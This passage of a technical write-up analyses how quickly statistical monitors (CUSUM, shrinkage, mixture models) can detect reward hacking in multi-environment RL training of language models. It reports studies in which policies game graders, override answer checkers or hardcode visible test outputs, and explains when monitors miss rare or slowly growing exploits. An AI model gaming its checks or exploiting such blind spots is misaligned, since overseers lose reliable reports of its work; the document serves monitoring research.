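The delay is logarithmic because the probability that healthy data resemble exploited data falls exponentially with the number of rollouts. After $n$ exploited rollouts, the typical results are about $e^{nI}$ times as likely under the exploit as under healthy behaviour, so a healthy environment produces results like these with a probability of roughly $e^{-nI}$. A detector that raises an alarm on such results after $n$ rollouts will therefore raise a false alarm about once in $e^{nI}$ observations. To limit false alarms to one in $\gamma$ observations, it needs $e^{nI}=\gamma$, which gives $n=\ln\gamma/I$.

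CUSUM reaches this limit to first order. In a simulation by Halme and Koivunen, the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 shifted by 0.5, which carries 0.125 nats per observation. The delay grew linearly with the logarithm of the average run length, with a slope of $1/0.125$, matching the bound. Making false alarms ten times rarer in that setting adds about $\ln 10/0.125\approx18$ observations to the delay.

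The basic bound applies when the distribution of the data after the change is known in advance. If $d$ of its parameters are unknown, the evidence required in the worst case rises by about $\tfrac{d}{2}\ln\ln\gamma$ nats for a large class of distributions. This increase is small when the only unknown is a single pass rate.

### From rollouts to training steps

When the exploit raises the pass rate from 0.40 to 0.70, the information per rollout is

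$$0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.40}+0.30\ln\frac{0.30}{0.60}\approx0.184\text{ nats}.$$

Suppose that the team accepts one false alarm per 1,000 steps over all 400 environments. Each environment's detector then needs an average run length of 400,000 steps, or 1,024,000 rollouts at 2.56 rollouts per step. The bound gives

$$\frac{\ln 1{,}024{,}000}{0.184}\approx75\text{ rollouts},\qquad \frac{75}{2.56}\approx29\text{ steps}.$$

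If the team watched only this environment, an average run length of 1,000 steps (2,560 rollouts) would be enough, and the delay would fall to about 43 rollouts, or 17 steps.

These figures treat rollouts as independent. With a correlation of 0.3 within groups, the design effect of 5.5 reduces the 2.56 rollouts per step to 0.47 effective ones. Detection then takes about 142 steps when watching all 400 environments and about 72 when watching only one. At a correlation of 0.5, the lowest value measured on FRAMES, the delay with 400 environments rises to about 211 steps, and at the LeetCode median of 0.74 it rises to about 290.

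Treating each group as one observation gives a slightly different answer. If pass probabilities follow beta distributions with a correlation of 0.3 before and after the change, a group of 16 rollouts carries 0.57 nats, and the bound is about 20 prompts, or 122 steps. Most of the gap between 122 and 142 steps arises because the average run length is a smaller number when counted in groups. A first-order formula is not accurate enough to show which count is better, so the delay can only be estimated as somewhat over 100 steps.

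The other methods have detection times in the same range. The threshold of 4,000,000 that e-d-BH sets for a lone environment is 15.2 nats, which takes about 27 prompts or 168 steps to accumulate. A fixed window with a Bonferroni correction for 24,000 tests needed 121 steps for a 50% chance of detection, but that calculation assumed the window opened exactly when the exploit began.

Smaller exploits take much longer to detect because the information per rollout grows roughly with the square of the jump.

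| Share of rollouts using the exploit | Pass rate | Information per rollout (nats) | Delay if rollouts are independent (steps) | Delay with a design effect of 5.5 (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.50 | 0.020 | 265 | 1,277 |
| 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.081 | 67 | 321 |
| 1/2 | 0.70 | 0.184 | 29 | 142 |
| 5/6 | 0.90 | 0.551 | 10 | 47 |

An exploit that stabilised at one rollout in six would probably remain undetected throughout a 1,000-step run.

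### Many tests cost little, thin sampling costs a lot

The table shows the penalties for extra tests and sparse sampling separately. Every cell uses a design effect of 5.5 and a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 steps.

| Rollouts per step from the exploited environment | Delay with one environment watched | Delay with 400 environments watched |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.35 steps | 0.53 steps |
| 2.56 | 72 steps | 142 steps |

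Watching 400 environments instead of one adds $\ln 400\approx6.0$ nats to the evidence required, which at most doubles the delay here. Cutting the environment's share of the batch to 1/400 multiplies the delay by more than 200. In general, testing $K$ environments adds a delay proportional to $\ln K$, while giving each one only $1/K$ of the batch multiplies the delay by about $K$.

Tolerating more false alarms speeds up detection only a little. Accepting one false alarm per 100 steps instead of one per 1,000 would save about 27 of the 142 steps, while doubling the environment's share of the prompts would save about 67.

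The logarithmic penalty applies when each environment has its own detector. A single detector estimating 400 new pass rates together would instead incur the penalty for unknown parameters, with $d = 400$. For an average run length of 1,000 steps, that penalty is $200\ln\ln1000$, or about 390 nats, compared with 6.9 for the first term, $\ln 1000$. Halme and Koivunen point out that the penalty for unknown parameters can exceed the first term when there are many streams. In their simulation with 100 streams, methods designed for changes in few streams had the shortest delays when only one stream changed.

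The proportional increase in delay depends on the sampling being fixed in advance. Halme and Koivunen describe a rule for a monitor that can observe only one stream at a time. The monitor moves to another stream when the current stream's CUSUM value returns to zero, and raises an alarm when the value crosses a threshold. When a single stream changes, this rule has the same first-order delay as a monitor that observes every stream at every step. The monitor usually leaves a healthy stream after a few observations, so most of the sampling goes to streams that look suspicious. An ordinary training run spreads its prompts evenly, so it doesn't get this benefit.

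### Exploits too rare to move the reward

An exploit may start in only a few rollouts. Suppose it appears in 0.5% of the rollouts in one environment, and all of those rollouts pass. The pass rate rises from 0.400 to 0.403, which provides about 0.00002 nats of evidence per rollout. Even if the rollouts were independent, detecting the exploit from the reward curve would take nearly 290,000 steps.

A developer would have to recognise the exploit by reading rollouts or searching them automatically. If the policy uses the exploit in 0.5% of rollouts, the first example takes an average of 200 rollouts, or 78 steps, to appear, and there is a 37% chance that none will have appeared by then. The wait is longer if the exploit works only on certain prompts. If it works on one prompt in 100, and the policy uses it in half of the rollouts on that prompt, the overall share is still 0.5%, but the first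 example takes an average of 100 prompts, or 625 steps, to appear.

If a search finds no instance of an exploit in $n$ independent observations, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its probability per observation at about $3/n$. The limit comes from solving $(1-p)^n=0.05$, which gives $p\approx-\ln(0.05)/n\approx3/n$ for large $n$. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the safety of medical treatments, recommends it for samples of more than 30.

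An environment produces 128 rollouts over 50 steps. If none of them contains an exploit and the rollouts are independent, the upper limit on the exploit's share of rollouts is about 2.3%. With the effective sample size of 23, an exact calculation gives a limit of about 12%. Ruling out an exploit that appears in 0.5% of rollouts would take 600 independent rollouts, or 234 steps. With a design effect of 5.5, it would take nearly 1,300 steps, which is longer than the run.

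The guide for medical reviews recommends asking how thorough the search for harmful effects was. This matters for rollouts too, because if a reviewer recognises only half of the exploiting rollouts, the upper limit on their true share doubles.

Pooling rollouts from the whole run does not solve the problem. If a reviewer finds no exploit in a full step of 1,024 rollouts, the upper limit on the exploit's rate across the run is 0.29%. An exploit that appears in half of one environment's rollouts accounts for only 0.125% of the run, so a full step could contain no examples of it.

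### How fast exploits spread in experiments

A delay of 142 steps matters more if exploits spread within 20 steps than if they take 2,000. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly exploits spread in CHERRL, a test setting with a known flaw planted in the grader. One model scores each answer for quality. A second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has an irrelevant feature, such as a particular phrase or a sentence praising the answer. The policy, Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters), trains on the combined score, while the researchers track the quality score separately.

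The recorded onset of hacking is the first step at which the smoothed average bonus and the smoothed share of top-scoring answers that use the shortcut both reach their thresholds. This step is the most common result across 12 combinations of thresholds, with the required share between 15% and 30%. Hacking is therefore already well under way at the recorded onset.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Onset step (range) |
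|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) |

The odds ratio compares how often good and bad answers used the feature early in training. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy learns such a feature sooner because ordinary learning reinforces it along with the good answers. The pattern is plausible, though it comes from only six runs. The two self-praise runs had the lowest ratios and the latest onsets. Two further combinations, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, showed no hacking during training.

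Once hacking began, it usually grew quickly. In every run except the one with the format bonus, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40% (apparently percentage points) over the next 100 steps. When the bonus rewarded particular words on HealthBench, use rose from 20% to 60% between steps 93 and 111. The format shortcut took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. Qwen3-4B produced the required format only 66% of the time when asked to, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

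Experiments on programming tasks show similar timescales. In one set of runs on LeetCode problems, the policy could define the function that tested its own code. Qwen3-4B attempted this in 0.09% of rollouts before training, and reward hacking took hold after about 80 to 100 training steps. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) used the same kind of loophole in most of its 325 training runs, which produced more than 19.3 million rollouts. The paper defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack.

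Deng and colleagues found that onset varied considerably even between runs with identical settings. When they used five runs to predict the median onset of five others with the same settings, the average error was 23.5%. A policy with a higher initial hacking rate could also take longer to reach the halfway point. The LeetCode figure of 80 to 100 steps is therefore a guide to the timescale, but developers could not use it to schedule a check.

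### Detecting an exploit while it grows

The Lorden-Lai bound applies to changes that happen all at once. For gradual changes, *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021) replaces the constant information per observation with the total information accumulated since the change began. To first order, the change can be detected when this total reaches the same $\ln\gamma$ threshold.

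An exploit provides little evidence while it is uncommon. If its share rises in a straight line to 50%, the rollouts collected during the rise provide about a third of the information they would have provided if the share had been 50% throughout. The table applies this to the invented run, assuming 400 monitored environments and a design effect of 5.5.

| Growth of the exploit's share | Steps from start to alarm | Share at the alarm |
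|---|---|---|
| Jumps to 50% | 142 | 50% |
| Rises to 50% over 100 steps, then stops | 209 | 50% |
| Rises to 100% over 200 steps | 161 | 80% |
| Rises to 100% over 40 steps | 57 | 100% |
| Rises to 50% over 2,000 steps | 1,190 | 30% |

If the exploit grew as fast as in most of the CHERRL runs, it would dominate the environment before the detector raised an alarm. The fastest case in the table has the shortest delay because an environment that passes every time provides strong evidence, but by then no honest attempts remain. These figures are optimistic because they assume the detector knows the growth curve. A CUSUM tuned to a pass rate of 0.70 would hardly react until the exploit's share passed 25%.

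A team might consider one long delay much worse than several short ones. For this case, Halme and Koivunen describe a version of CUSUM with a delay penalty that is multiplied by $\beta$ with each additional observation. It adds $\ln\beta$ to the statistic at every update, so the threshold must be higher to keep the same average run length. The method changes how the detector balances short and long delays without adding any information.

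### Whether thin sampling also slows the exploit

The CHERRL and LeetCode runs each trained on one dataset or coding setting, so every step gave the policy many chances to learn the exploit. In a mixed run, the flawed grader scores only a few of the samples in each step. The policy can learn the exploit only from those samples, and the monitor can detect it only from them, so both learning and detection should be slower.

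The LeetCode runs used 256 rollouts per step, so 80 to 100 steps produced about 20,000 to 26,000 rollouts. An environment in the invented run would take 8,000 to 10,000 steps to produce that many. The 142-step detection delay covers only about 360 rollouts. If learning depended only on the number of rollouts from the flawed environment, the model would barely begin to learn the exploit in a 1,000-step run.

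If the exploit's growth and the evidence against it both depend only on the number of rollouts from the environment, adding environments to the mix slows both by the same factor, and the exploit's share at the time of the alarm stays the same. In the last row of the table, the share rises to 50% over 2,000 steps, or about 5,100 rollouts from the environment. This is close to the HealthBench growth rate, if the HealthBench steps also contained 256 rollouts each. The alarm would come at a share of about 30% whether the mix contained four environments or 400.

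The policy also takes longer to discover the exploit. At the initial rate of 0.09%, it would produce its first exploiting rollout after about four steps of a LeetCode run, but only after about 430 steps in one environment of the invented run. Training cannot reinforce the exploit there until then. Deng and colleagues found that sampling more rollouts per prompt could make exploitation begin earlier. They explain that a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare exploit.

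Deng and colleagues also varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. At a rate of 0.00003, down from the usual 0.00007, both their simulator and their small sample of real runs predicted the median onset with zero error. This would happen if most runs at that rate never reached the halfway point, because they record the final step as the onset for such runs. That explanation fits the idea that smaller updates can delay an exploit considerably, though a lower learning rate also slows everything else the policy learns.

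However, the slowdown need not be proportional to the environment's share of the data. The LeetCode runs used AdamW, which rescales each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradients, so a weight that matters mainly for one environment could still change substantially when that environment appears.

How much the policy learns from each exploiting rollout also varies. In a group of 16 rollouts, an exploit has an advantage of 1.13 if six others pass honestly, but 3.87 if all the others fail. A difficult prompt can therefore reinforce an exploit more than three times as strongly as an easier one. Deng and colleagues saw early onsets when training moved from easy prompts to hard ones. They suggest a related reason, that correct answers become rarer late in training and compete less with the exploit.

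The argument is weaker still when environments share a flaw. If 20 environments in the invented run use the same faulty grader, together they supply 51 rollouts per step and could reach the LeetCode total in 400 to 500 steps. Detection speeds up by a similar factor only if the developer pools the curves from those environments.

The policy can also learn to hack in one kind of task and then hack in another. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained models in an environment where they could override the program that checked their answers, then tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. The hacking rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 0.03 before training to 0.38 afterwards. On HumanEval, models hacked by writing code that returned the expected answers to the visible tests, rather than by overriding the checker.

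Part of this increase may come from the supervised training on synthetic examples that preceded reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues report that reinforcement learning increased the transfer in every model they tested, and conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit the grader. In SimHack's model of training, hacking on one prompt can also raise the chance of hacking on others.

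Because hacking can transfer between environments, the policy could learn it from thousands of rollouts elsewhere in the mix and bring it to an environment that supplies only 2.56 rollouts per step. The exploit could then grow there as quickly as in a run on a single dataset, despite the thin sampling, while evidence about that environment would still arrive slowly. After confirming an alarm in one environment, the developer should therefore check related environments for similar behaviour, including those with too little data to trigger an alarm.

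## Shrinking each environment's estimate toward the run average

In 50 steps, one environment of the invented run supplies about 23 effective rollouts, while the other 399 together supply more than 9,000. Shrinkage uses those other rollouts to improve each environment's estimate by pulling it toward the average of all environments, more strongly the fewer samples the environment has. This makes the 400 estimates much more accurate as a whole, but it hides the isolated jump that an exploit produces.

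### The normal hierarchical model

Until now, every healthy environment in the invented run has had a pass rate of exactly 0.40. Real environments differ, so suppose that the healthy pass rates form a bell curve around the run average $M = 0.40$, with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 0.05. The pass rate $y_j$ observed in environment $j$ then differs from $M$ partly because the environment's true rate $\theta_j$ does, and partly because of sampling error with standard deviation $s$:

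$$\theta_j \sim N(M,\tau^2), \qquad y_j \mid \theta_j \sim N(\theta_j, s^2).$$

An estimate that moves a fraction $w$ of the way from $M$ to $y_j$ has an expected squared error of $w^2s^2 + (1-w)^2\tau^2$. The first term is the sampling noise that remains in the estimate, and the second is the true difference between environments that the estimate ignores. The sum is smallest at

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2},$$

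where it equals $ws^2$. With $\tau = 0.05$ and $s = 0.102$, the weight on the environment's own data is about 0.195.

This calculation requires $\tau$, which nobody knows in advance. James and Stein found in 1961 that the data can supply it. With $K$ environments that have equal sampling errors, and with the run average estimated by $\bar y$, their estimator is

$$\hat\theta_j = \bar y + \left(1-\frac{(K-3)\,s^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}\right)(y_j-\bar y).$$

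If the observations vary no more than expected from sampling error alone, the bracket is close to zero and every estimate moves almost all the way to the average. If they vary much more, the estimates hardly move. For four or more independent normal observations with a known common variance, the shrunken estimates have a lower expected total squared error than the raw averages, whatever the true values are.

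The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* uses shrinkage to predict 18 baseball players' batting averages for the rest of the 1970 season from each player's first 45 at-bats. The shrunken predictions had 28% of the raw averages' total squared error. The data were hits and misses rather than normally distributed observations, but the chapter describes the effect as quite insensitive to the exact distribution.

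Reinforcement learning can use the same idea in the weight update. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) replaces the group mean in the advantage calculation with a blend of that mean and the batch mean. As the paper notes, rewards are not Gaussian, so the classical guarantee does not directly apply there either.

### Pass counts and the beta-binomial version

For pass-or-fail rewards, a beta distribution can describe the spread of true pass rates. If its parameters are $a$ and $b$, and an environment then passes $x$ of $n$ independent rollouts, the estimate of its pass rate is

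$$\frac{a+x}{a+b+n}.$$

The other environments in effect contribute $a+b$ imaginary rollouts, of which $a$ passed. A mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.05 correspond to $a = 38$ and $b = 57$, or 95 imaginary rollouts. An environment with 23 effective rollouts and a 70% pass rate gets an estimate of $(38+16.1)/(95+23)\approx0.46$. The weight on its own data is $23/118$, again about 0.195. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) scores language models on benchmarks in a similar way, using a Dirichlet prior, which extends the beta prior to answers with more than two possible grades.

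Using the effective sample size here is a shortcut. A fuller model would have a third level, with rollouts inside prompts and prompts inside environments.

### Estimating the spread from the run

The variance of the observed pass rates across environments is the sum of $\tau^2$ and the sampling variance, so a developer can estimate $\tau^2$ by subtraction:

$$\hat\tau^2 = \text{Var}(y_j) - s^2.$$

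In the invented run this is about $0.0128-0.0103 = 0.0025$. *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (2025) uses this kind of correction to estimate how much average reward varies between prompts. Maximum likelihood is an alternative for counts. The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes* uses it to fit a gamma distribution to the number of claims on 9,461 car insurance policies. A developer could fit $a$ and $b$ to pass counts the same way.

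Even with 400 environments, the estimate is rough. Its 95% range is about 0.03 to 0.065, which corresponds to weights between 0.07 and 0.29. With only 21 environments and equally noisy data, the subtraction would give a negative number about 29% of the time. The usual practice is then to set $\hat\tau$ to zero, which makes every environment's estimate equal to the run average.

An error in the within-group correlation causes an error in $\tau$. If the developer treated all 128 rollouts as independent, the assumed sampling variance would be only 0.0019. The subtraction would give a $\tau$ of 0.105 and a weight of 0.85, and most of the noise from having only eight prompts would stay in the estimates.

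### What the healthy environments gain

Shrinkage reduces the typical error for a healthy environment from 0.102 to 0.045. To get the same precision from raw averages, the developer would need about five times as many prompts.

Shrinkage also removes false extremes. The highest raw pass rate among 400 healthy environments would be about 0.74, even though the highest true rate would be about 0.55. A developer who sorted the raw curves would often find a healthy environment above an exploited one with a pass rate of 0.70. About 15 healthy environments would have raw rates of at least 0.60, but none would have a shrunken estimate that high. The environment with a raw rate of 0.74 would have an estimate of 0.47.

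### What the exploited environment loses

The exploited environment receives the same treatment. If its observed rate is 0.70, the shrunken estimate is

$$0.40 + 0.195\times0.30 \approx 0.46,$$

so a jump of 0.30 appears as one of 0.06. The 95% interval under the model runs from 0.37 to 0.55, which excludes the true rate of 0.70 and includes the normal rate of 0.40. Even if every rollout in the environment passed, the estimate would be only 0.52.

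The loss is greatest in the smallest strata. The table shows the model's estimates for an observed jump of 0.30 when $\tau = 0.05$ and the correlation within groups is 0.3.

| Prompts in the window | Steps needed at an equal share | Sampling error $s$ | Weight on own data | Reported jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | 0.203 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 50 | 0.102 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 32 | 200 | 0.051 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
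| 128 | 800 | 0.025 | 0.80 | 0.24 |

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, used samples of unequal size to estimate the prevalence of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador relative to what each city's age distribution would predict. The city with the highest raw figure, an excess of 29%, also had the largest standard error. Shrinkage reduced its figure to 3.5% and moved it from first place to twelfth. The city in second place had an excess of 21% with a much smaller standard error, and its figure fell only to 19%.

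When every environment has the same amount of data, shrinkage doesn't change their order. An alarm threshold of 0.77 on the raw curve would become 0.47 on the shrunken curve, and a detector using the new threshold would flag the same environments. Errors arise when someone reads the size of the jump from the shrunken curve or keeps the old threshold. When environments have different amounts of data, shrinkage also changes their order, and an exploited environment with few samples can fall far down the list.

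These results are consistent with the James-Stein theorem, which concerns the total error. In the invented run with one exploit, shrinkage lowers the expected total squared error by about 79% but makes the error for the exploited environment 5.7 times as large. A simulation in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* shows the same pattern with ten means, one of them far from the rest. Shrinkage improved the estimates of the other nine and reduced the total error from 10.12 to 8.13, but the outlier's error rose from 1.08 to 2.04. According to *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022), such outliers also reduce the benefit of shrinkage for the whole collection, because they make the other values look more spread out than they are.

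The worst case grows with the number of environments. Efron and Morris put the largest possible error for a single component at about $K/4$ times the raw error, or 100 times with 400 environments. A pass rate cannot reach that error, because the outlier would have to lie about 20 standard errors from the average. KL to the reference policy has no upper limit, so an exploit could bring that metric closer to the worst case.

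### Limited translation and heavy tails

In 1971, Efron and Morris proposed compromises between the shrunken estimate and the raw one. Their limited-translation estimator follows James-Stein but never moves an estimate more than a set distance from the observation. If the limit is $D$ standard errors, an observation above the average gets the estimate

$$\max\left(\hat\theta_j,\; y_j - D\,s\right),$$

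and the rule for observations below the average is the mirror image.

The best hitter in the baseball data, Roberto Clemente, had an early average of 0.400 and finished the season at 0.346. James-Stein predicted 0.294 for him, while limiting the shift from his early average to one standard error gave 0.334. The limit lost only about 10% of the total gain. Efron and Morris report that a slightly tighter limit kept 80% of the gain and reduced the worst possible error for any one player from 4.60 times the raw error to 1.52 times.

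With $D = 1$, the exploited environment's estimate is 0.60 instead of 0.46. Its expected squared error falls from 5.7 to about 2 times the raw error, and the healthy environments keep roughly 88% of their gain. But the limit also affects about a quarter of the healthy environments. The one with a raw rate of 0.74 would have an estimate of 0.64, above the exploited one. Limited translation makes large jumps visible again, but it doesn't help tell which are real.

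A heavy-tailed prior has a similar effect without a fixed limit. Under a normal prior, the correction grows in proportion to an observation's distance from the average, because distant true values are almost impossible. Under a Student-t prior they are only unusual, so the correction shrinks once there is good evidence for a distant value. With three degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.05, the t prior gives an estimate of 0.13 for the jump of 0.30 after 50 steps, compared with 0.06 under the normal prior. If the environment still showed the same jump after 200 steps, the estimates would be 0.26 and 0.15. The heavy tail therefore helps most once the environment has several dozen prompts.

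### Mixtures and the local false discovery rate

Both remedies treat an exploited environment as an extreme member of the healthy population. A two-component mixture treats it as a member of a different population. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of environments is exploited, and let $f_0(y)$ and $f_1(y)$ be the probability densities of an observed jump $y$ in healthy and exploited environments. By Bayes' rule,

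$$P(\text{exploited}\mid y)=\frac{\pi f_1(y)}{\pi f_1(y)+(1-\pi)f_0(y)}.$$

The probability that the environment is healthy, which is one minus this, is called the local false discovery rate.

Suppose that 1% of environments are exploited, and that their true pass rates lie 0.30 above the run average with a standard deviation of 0.10. After adding sampling error, the density of an observed jump of 0.30 is 2.80 for exploited environments and 0.105 for healthy ones. The observation is about 27 times as likely under an exploit, but healthy environments are 99 times as common. This gives

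$$\frac{0.01\times2.80}{0.01\times2.80+0.99\times0.105}\approx21\%.$$

A probability of 21% is a reason to look more closely, whereas a shrunken pass rate of 0.46 would attract no attention. The probability rises quickly with the size of the jump, from 3% at 0.20 to 76% at 0.40. If the observed jump were still 0.30 with 100 steps of data, the probability would rise to 72%. In an environment with only two prompts, the same jump would raise the probability only from 1% to 2.5%.

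The local rate differs from the FDR that Benjamini-Hochberg controls, which covers all flagged environments together. Among environments with a jump of almost exactly 0.30, 79% would be healthy. If a developer flagged every environment with a jump of 0.30 or more, about 44% of the flags would be false, because the group would also include much larger jumps that are almost certainly real. The local rate is therefore better suited to deciding what to do about a single environment.

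These probabilities depend heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows for a jump of 0.30 after 50 steps.

| Assumed share of exploited environments | $\tau = 0.03$ | $\tau = 0.05$ | $\tau = 0.08$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (one in 400) | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| 1% | 29% | 21% | 12% |
| 5% | 68% | 58% | 41% |

The run provides hundreds of healthy environments to estimate $\tau$ from, but perhaps only one exploited environment, or none. The share of exploited environments and the typical size of their jumps must therefore come from earlier runs or from judgement. These two numbers affect the ranking of equally sampled environments much less than they affect the estimated probability that each one is exploited, so a team that always inspects the five most suspicious environments can tolerate a poor guess.

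### Shrinking toward a family or the environment's own history

Each environment's estimate could instead be shrunk toward the average of its family of environments. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* describes a similar choice of target, shrinking kidney-function scores toward a regression line on age, so that each volunteer's score moves toward the level typical for their age.

Shrinking toward the family's average works well if the policy exploits every member of the family, because the average then rises to about 0.70 and each estimate moves toward the correct value. It works badly if the policy exploits only one member. Members of a family should resemble each other more than environments in general do, so $\tau$ is smaller within the family and the shrinkage is stronger. If $\tau$ were 0.03, the weight on each member's own data would fall to 0.08, and a jump of 0.30 in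 one member would raise its estimate by only about 0.02.

An environment's own history is a useful target because it separates a lasting difference from a change. An environment that has always had a pass rate of 0.55 isn't suspicious, but one that has just risen from 0.40 to 0.55 might be. If each environment's healthy rate were known exactly and did not drift, variation in healthy rates could not explain a jump. The same jump of 0.30, measured from the environment's own healthy rate, would then give a 36% probability of an exploit instead of 21%.

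The environment's historical average is also noisy. With 200 earlier steps, its standard error is 0.051, about as large as the spread between environments that the historical average is meant to replace. Shrinking the historical average toward the run average gives a better baseline, and the probability becomes about 26%. This shrinkage doesn't harm the monitor if the historical window ends before the exploit begins. The developer compares the shrunken baseline with the raw recent data.

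### Whether shrinkage makes corrections unnecessary

Shrinkage reduces the number of extreme estimates, so some statisticians regard it as a replacement for Bonferroni and similar corrections. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that the multiple comparisons problem largely disappears in a Bayesian hierarchical (multilevel) model. Classical corrections leave the estimates unchanged and widen the intervals around them. A multilevel model moves the estimates toward each other, but only moves them strongly when noise could explain most of their differences.

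Their algebra shows how this affects a comparison between two groups. Shrinkage reduces both the difference and its standard error, but it reduces the difference more. The z-score of the comparison becomes

$$z_{\text{multilevel}} = z_{\text{raw}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2/\tau^2}}.$$

The same factor applies when comparing one environment with a known average. In the invented run, the factor is 0.44, which lowers the exploit's z from 2.95 to 1.30.

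Gelman and colleagues tested the idea in simulations based on a study of exam coaching in eight schools. The true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points, and the standard errors ranged from 9 to 18. Without correction, at least one of the 28 comparisons between schools was statistically significant in 47% of 1,000 simulations, compared with 5% in the multilevel analysis. The direction of the difference was correct in only 63% of the significant comparisons without correction, compared with 89% in the multilevel analysis.

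When true differences are large, the multilevel model can detect more of them than a corrected test. On fourth-grade mathematics scores from the American states, it flagged more pairs of states as clearly different than an FDR procedure did. This example involves many comparisons, but most of the differences are real, and Gelman and colleagues see no reason to demand stronger evidence for each one.

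They also question whether corrections control the right error. In social science, they say, an effect is almost never exactly zero, so they care less about wrongly rejecting a zero effect than about getting an effect's sign or size wrong. This argument applies poorly to exploit monitoring. The developer wants to know whether the policy has started to use an exploit in an environment, and in most environments it has not, even though pass rates certainly differ between environments. Gelman and colleagues accept that truly zero effects can make sense in genetics, where a few genes are active among thousands of inactive ones. A run with one exploit in 400 environments is more like that case than like a comparison of schools.

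Their simulation also drew the true effects from a bell curve, as the multilevel model assumes. They acknowledge that their approach relies more on the model, which must treat the groups as exchangeable, meaning that nothing known beforehand suggests one should be higher than another. Any such knowledge should go into the model, which they expect to be difficult when the groups have a complicated structure. In one example, they suggest a prior with heavy tails to allow for larger effects. For exploits, a mixture is probably better, but the result then depends on the assumed share of exploited environments.

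Another objection is that a multilevel model does not hold false alarms to a set rate. Suppose a developer flags an environment when the normal model gives at least a 95% probability that its pass rate is above the run average. In the invented run this requires a raw z of 3.72, which is close to the Bonferroni threshold of 3.66 only by coincidence. With 4,000 environments the Bonferroni threshold would rise to 4.21, while the multilevel threshold would stay at 3.72 as long as $\tau$ and $s$ were unchanged. At that threshold, healthy environments would produce about 0.17 flags per window with 400 environments and 1.7 with 4,000.

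Most of those flagged environments would have above-average pass rates, so the model's conclusion would be correct, but they would still be false alarms for a team looking for exploits.

Intervals from hierarchical models can have good coverage on average over true values drawn from the assumed population. Morris (2012) reports that, on data comparing hospitals, one such model's intervals had adequate coverage of this kind for every individual hospital. An exploited environment does not come from the healthy population, and in the invented run its 95% interval would almost never contain its true pass rate. About 95% of the run's 400 intervals would still contain their true rates, so a check of average coverage would not reveal the problem.

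### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

Evaluators of finished models have begun to use these methods. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present *HiBayES*, a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute for evaluations with nested data, such as repeated attempts at questions within several subject areas. They recommend it especially when an evaluation has fewer than 20 data points. Like Gelman and colleagues, they consider adjustments for multiple comparisons unnecessary because a single model estimates all the parameters together.

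One of their examples compares the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, on coding and reasoning benchmarks, with 1,257 coding answers and 6,768 reasoning answers. The hierarchical estimates, 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, were close to the raw averages because thousands of answers outweigh any pull toward a common mean. The overall scores differed more, because the raw average gave more weight to reasoning, which had more questions, while the hierarchical estimate lay halfway between the two subjects. In contrast, the estimate for an environment with only eight prompts in a window would depend mostly on the hierarchical model's assumptions.

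Luettgau and colleagues answer the common objection that priors are subjective by noting that analysts state them openly, so others can criticise them. They also recommend prior predictive checks, which means simulating data from the model before fitting it and seeing whether the results look reasonable. Such a check would expose the weakness of the normal model here. With $\tau = 0.05$, a true pass rate of 0.70 lies six standard deviations above the average, so the model would produce one about once in a billion environments. A developer who believes exploits happen would have to reject this prior.

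Their rule for declaring two results equivalent would be risky in a monitor. They propose it for comparing language models, and under it two scores are equivalent when the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. In the invented example, the run average's interval of about 0.39 to 0.41 lies inside the exploited environment's interval of 0.37 to 0.55. The exploited environment would therefore count as equivalent to the average, largely because it has so little data.

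The disagreement about Bayesian methods continues in AI evaluation. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) takes a frequentist approach, which judges a method by how often it errs over repeated use, but concedes that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence in favour of Bayesian methods. The choice matters for a monitor because a Bayesian detector can fail to control its false alarms when its assumptions are wrong, as Lu, Chen and Li's detector did in simulations.

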